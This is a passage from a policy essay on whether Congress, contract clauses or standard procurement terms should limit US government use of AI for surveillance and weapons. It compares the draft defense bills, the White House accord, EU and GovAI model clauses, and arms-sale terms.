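The Senate draft may be weakest on surveillance, where Anthropic thought existing law was most out of date. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. NOTUS describes a ban on tracking "constitutionally protected groups or individuals", which sounds narrower.

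The Pentagon office in the earlier example, which bought location data and profiled 10,000 Americans, would have broken the law under the first description. Under the second, a government lawyer could argue that the ban covers only people singled out for something the Constitution protects, such as their religion or their part in a protest, so the profiles might be legal.

The Arms Control Association judges the committee's surveillance language less specific than that of the other Democratic senators' bills. Slotkin's bill makes the ban one of its three main provisions, while Schiff's and Kelly's deal mostly with weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill may have the most useful wording for a contract. As introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), it defines a "persistent person-centric analytic product" as a dossier, watchlist, score, profile or other record organized mainly around one identifiable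 person. An auditor could count such records, and the office's 10,000 profiles would clearly qualify.

### Would a statute make the clause unnecessary?

A statute that binds the buyer is a more direct way than a contract clause to stop vendors from undercutting each other's restrictions. If Congress forbids the Pentagon to use AI to profile people in the United States, no company can win a contract by permitting it, because the profiling would still be illegal.

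A statute would also limit what the Pentagon can do under contracts it has already signed. An any-lawful-use term covers only lawful uses, so each new ban Congress passes would narrow what the term allows. The agreements with Google and xAI, which accepted the broadest terms in 2026, would become stricter even if neither company asked for it.

A contract clause would still be useful alongside the statutory bans. The defense bill binds the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, but not the FBI or the immigration agencies, which could buy the same model and build the same profiles. A clause in GSA's master contracts could cover those agencies. A clause can also give vendors what the bans do not, such as a right to ask about a suspected breach, a right to sue, and access for an outside auditor. If the statute left "profile" undefined, the clause could define it. The statute would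 in turn make the clause easier to enforce in court.

Congress has recently required terms in AI contracts, but those terms impose duties on vendors. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the fiscal 2026 defense act required the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI systems and then amend its procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to apply those standards to contractors. Congress could similarly require the Pentagon to write a limit on its own use of AI into every AI contract.

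According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), both chambers' bills would presume that the Pentagon has government-purpose rights to everything a contractor delivers. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to prove its right to them by clear and convincing evidence.

The Chamber represents businesses that would lose from this, so it may overstate the harm. Such rights mainly concern copying and sharing, and would not by themselves let an agency ignore a ban on surveillance. Still, the combination suggests that lawmakers are more willing to limit the Pentagon's conduct themselves than to let suppliers limit it. The Chamber likes another provision of the House bill, which would create an ombudsman and an outside mediation body to settle intellectual property disputes. A similar body could hear disputes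 about use restrictions faster than a court.

### Will any of this become law?

The House passed its own version of the defense bill on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). It would require less than the Senate draft. The Pentagon would have to report AI failures and, within a year, update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions to use force. The new policy would have to cover human responsibility, testing and record-keeping, but the Pentagon would decide most of its content. The week before, Representative Don Beyer had proposed a firmer rule, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would put human command responsibility into permanent law.

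Disputes unrelated to its AI limits held up the bill. Most House Democrats voted against it to protest the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. House leaders also attached a disputed voting bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged negotiators to put robust limits in the final text in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Congress does not appear to have published a final text by early December.

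If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the next one will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who helped write the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee as its senior Democrat. In "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026), WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Democrats may therefore see an advantage in waiting, while Republicans may prefer to settle the wording now.

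Either way, the president has to sign the bill or Congress has to override a veto. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before but points to the same obstacle. A defense bill is a good place for a limit that a president dislikes, because vetoing the bill puts the whole year's defense policy at risk. Trump vetoed one in December 2020 and Congress overrode the veto within days, but a limit on military AI by itself would probably attract far fewer Republican votes than that override did.

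### Does the White House accept limits on itself?

The White House has shown it can get rival AI companies to accept the same terms. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

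These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with companies on September 29. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'..." (November 2026).

The accord works a little like a standard clause, because common deadlines make it harder for one company to save money by hiring its auditor later than the others. But the commitments are voluntary, and the reported ones are all duties on vendors, not limits on what an agency may do with AI.

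That omission is only weak evidence about the White House's views, because the accord concerns how companies manage risk, not how the government uses what it buys. NSPM-11 is better evidence because it covers government use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as speeding up adoption and revoking certain Biden administration restrictions. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, interprets it as offering closer collaboration to companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. If the White House had wanted common limits on itself, it could have put them in this memorandum.

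The Biden administration accepted such limits in October 2024, when it issued a framework for AI in national security. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing human control over a president's nuclear decisions. It applied regardless of which company supplied the model. Under the current administration, it looks easy to get a common limit on vendors, but a common limit on the government looks unlikely unless Congress requires it.

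### What do other public buyers put in their contracts?

European, Australian and American local governments have written standard terms for buying AI, but almost none of those terms restrain the buyer.

| Terms | Limits on the buyer | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| EU model contractual clauses for AI | Few; the contract states the system's intended purpose | Any public body in the EU, voluntarily |
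| Australian government model clauses | Few | Mainly federal agencies |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Few | American cities, counties and states, voluntarily |
| US foreign military sales terms | Yes, on how the buyer may use weapons | Foreign governments that buy through Washington |

The EU clauses grew out of standard terms that the city of Amsterdam began drafting in 2018. The current version, from March 2025, has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. Suppliers promise to manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The buyer fills in the intended purpose, so a city could define it narrowly and hold its own staff to it, but the clauses would also allow a broad definition.

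European buyers have less need for such limits because the law already binds them. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned several uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A police force cannot get around those bans by changing suppliers. But the act exempts military and national security uses, so it does not address the questions that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

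The act gives suppliers' restrictions some legal force. It requires a public body to use a high-risk system according to the supplier's instructions, so a buyer may break the law by using the system in a way the instructions forbid. A rival can still undercut a supplier by writing looser instructions, but if the winning supplier's instructions include a restriction, the act makes it easier to enforce.

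In the United States, San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have since joined. Its template agreement asks vendors to disclose how their systems perform, report incidents and protect public data. Cities that want to limit their own use of AI have usually passed ordinances instead. San Francisco banned its departments from using facial recognition in 2019. The ban applied to every vendor's product, but in 2024 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had asked other agencies to run face searches for them. A limit in an AI contract could fail in the same way unless it covered work an agency asks others to do.

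Nobody appears to have measured how often buyers use the EU, Australian or GovAI terms. Researchers could do so by collecting signed contracts, checking how much of the model text remained after negotiation, and comparing the vendors' final terms with their first offers. Downloads and membership lists would not measure use, because an agency can join a coalition and still sign the vendor's standard contract.

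Allied defense ministries do not appear to have published standard contract clauses limiting their own use of AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence put its main AI rules in an internal directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. Like the Pentagon's directive, it binds the staff of the department that issued it, and that department can rewrite it.

Those ministries do accept limits on how they use other products. When a foreign government buys weapons through the US government, the standard terms restrict their use to purposes such as self-defense and internal security, and forbid transferring them without American consent. US law requires these limits, so an American manufacturer can't drop them to win the sale. After Turkey used American weapons to invade Cyprus in 1974, Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey.

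Military buyers can accept a common limit on use, partly because the supplier is a powerful state whose weapons they want. An AI company selling to its own government has much less leverage. Buyers can also buy from other countries, as Turkey did when it bought a Russian air defense system in 2017.

### Should limits wait for a law?

The democratic objection to all such clauses is that elected lawmakers should set limits on war and surveillance in public, because these are political choices. A procurement official answers to voters only indirectly, and AI companies may have helped draft the clause. On this view, neither the official nor the companies should forbid a use that Congress has left legal.

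This objection, like the Pentagon's complaint about a corporate veto, is weaker when an agency writes the clause itself, especially after public comment. The clause would restrain officials, not citizens, and an elected president may tell officials not to do something the law allows. The objection also applies to a standard term permitting any lawful use. GSA's first draft would have overridden vendors' restrictions across much of the civilian government without a vote by Congress.

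Supporters of clauses reply that the law is too slow. Gillibrand told NOTUS that she does not believe current law is keeping up with AI. For example, members of both parties proposed the nuclear ban in 2023, the Arms Control Association notes, but three years later, arguments about Iran and voting rules are still delaying a final vote. If Congress takes that long over a limit with little open opposition, its silence about purchased data doesn't show that it approves of profiling.

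Contracts can set limits faster than legislation, but only when the buyer wants them. GSA took about seven months to go from its first draft to a clause in force, and the Pentagon tightened OpenAI's surveillance terms within a few days of a public backlash. But an agency that opposes a limit can refuse to sign indefinitely, in which case even slow legislation would be quicker. Horowitz, who was fairly relaxed about the Pentagon rewriting its own policy, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by requiring in law that a human make the decision to use force.

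An expiry date could meet part of the democratic objection. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress let detailed rules on autonomous weapons lapse after one or two years, so that lawmakers have to review them. A contract clause could likewise bar a use for two years or until Congress passes a law on it, whichever comes first. If Congress then allowed the use, the agency would drop the limit from every contract, and a vendor that still wanted the limit would have to negotiate for it alone.
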